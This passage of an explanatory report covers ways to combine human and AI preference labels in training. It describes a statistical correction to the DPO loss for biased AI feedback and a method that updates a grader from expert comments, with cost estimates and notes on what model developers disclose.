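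Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea to DPO. Let ℓ be the DPO loss on one pair. With N AI-labelled pairs and n pairs that have both kinds of label, the corrected loss is

average of ℓ(AI label) over the N pairs − average of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the n pairs.

The weight w adjusts for differences between the answers in the two sets. If p_A is the probability of an answer under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers, and p_H its probability under the source of the human-labelled ones, then

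w = [p_A(y₁) × p_A(y₂)] / [p_H(y₁) × p_H(y₂)].

When both sets come from the same model, w is 1.

Xia and colleagues derive a bound on how far the trained student falls short of the best possible one. It grows in proportion to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w).

Here v measures the complexity of the set of possible students and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. A smaller ν reduces the number of human labels needed. The result rests on four assumptions:

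- The Bradley–Terry formula describes human preferences, and one of the possible students can represent them.
- Answers that matter are not extremely rare in either set, which keeps w within limits.
- The set of possible students has limited complexity.
- AI and human labels disagree at a rate of about ν.

The method also treats the human labels as accurate and independent. A developer who reuses human labels for pairs selected by a router would have to adjust for each pair's chance of selection. Otherwise, the difficulty of the selected pairs would make the AI labeller look worse than it is.

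To test the method, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in existing datasets and treated the result as AI labels. They then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In another test, they used labels from the small model Qwen3-1.7B as the AI labels and labels from Qwen3-30B in place of human labels. The table gives the share of comparisons with reference answers that the student won, as judged by a model.

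| Test | Simple mixing | Corrected loss | All labels from the better source | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, a weak model's errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first two tests used human labels, but their errors were random reversals, which more data can average out. The weak model's errors are more realistic, and the correction closed only 60% of the gap in that test. The main comparisons also leave out a student trained only on the 20% of labels that were good, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed.

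Even 20% may be a large number of labels. If the researchers used all of the roughly 92,000 summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues counted, 20% would be about 18,000 human labels, which would cost about $12,000 at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per label.

A second version of the method directly estimates how often people would prefer the student's answers, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry formula. On summaries, it won 71.7% of comparisons, more than simple mixing (66.2%) but less than an existing method without the correction (73.1%).

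### Updating the grader during training

Ye and Benton use expert comments to repair the grader as the student changes:

1. The expert writes comments on the student's outputs and scores them.
2. The researchers fine-tune the grader to reproduce the expert's comments and scores.
3. The student trains against the grader for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert reviews new outputs, and the researchers update the grader and continue.

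A cheaper version leaves the grader unchanged and uses a model to turn the expert's comments into written grading instructions. The last column shows how much of the improvement from direct training on the expert's scores each method achieved.

| Student and method | Outputs the expert reviewed | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new grading instructions | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
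| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned grader | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned grader | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned grader | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | 100% |

For Haiku, new grading instructions achieved about 35%, which is no better than the 39% from the original grader.

Training Qwen3-8B directly on the expert's scores took roughly 150,000 reviews. The researchers achieved 80% of the improvement with as few as about 7,500 reviews, a twentieth as many. The full improvement took about 50,000, a third as many as direct training. If a human expert needed 15 minutes to read and comment on a 1,000-word story, at $105 an hour, 7,500 reviews would cost about $197,000 and 50,000 would cost about $1.3 million.

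The written comments were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even after updates, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. But the expert was a Claude model throughout, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice, so the savings with human experts could be very different.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to guide a judge, in which software finds human-labelled pairs similar to each new pair and adds them to the judge's prompt as examples. In Ye and Benton's experiments, using the same examples for all tasks was largely ineffective, but using separate examples for each task achieved about 35% of the improvement for Qwen3-8B.

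### Why these methods can do better than simple mixing

Banerjee and colleagues found that simply mixing human and synthetic data did not help. Each human label in a mixed dataset is just one more example, so a large number of biased AI labels can outweigh it.

Suppose a developer adds 100 random human labels to the biased labeller's 1,000. In pairs where the shorter answer is better, about 130 labels then favour the shorter answer and 200 still favour the longer one. If a router instead replaces 100 of the AI labels in those pairs with human ones, about 167 favour the shorter answer and 133 favour the longer one.

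The statistical correction uses the 100 random labels to estimate how often the AI labeller is wrong, then applies that estimate to all 1,000 pairs. Updating the grader has a wider effect, because each human comment can change all the scores the grader gives later.

The correction could not have fixed Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures as they stood, because it needs both an AI label and a human label for the same pairs, and their human and synthetic datasets contained different requests and answers.

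### What developers disclose

Some older projects, such as Bai and colleagues' Constitutional AI, reported how many human and AI labels they used. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. Many teams new to preference training use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human data.

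Lambert also writes that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models. Apart from preference labels, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Mercor's reported payments to contractors show that demand for human experts remains high, but they don't show how much of the experts' work goes into preference labels.
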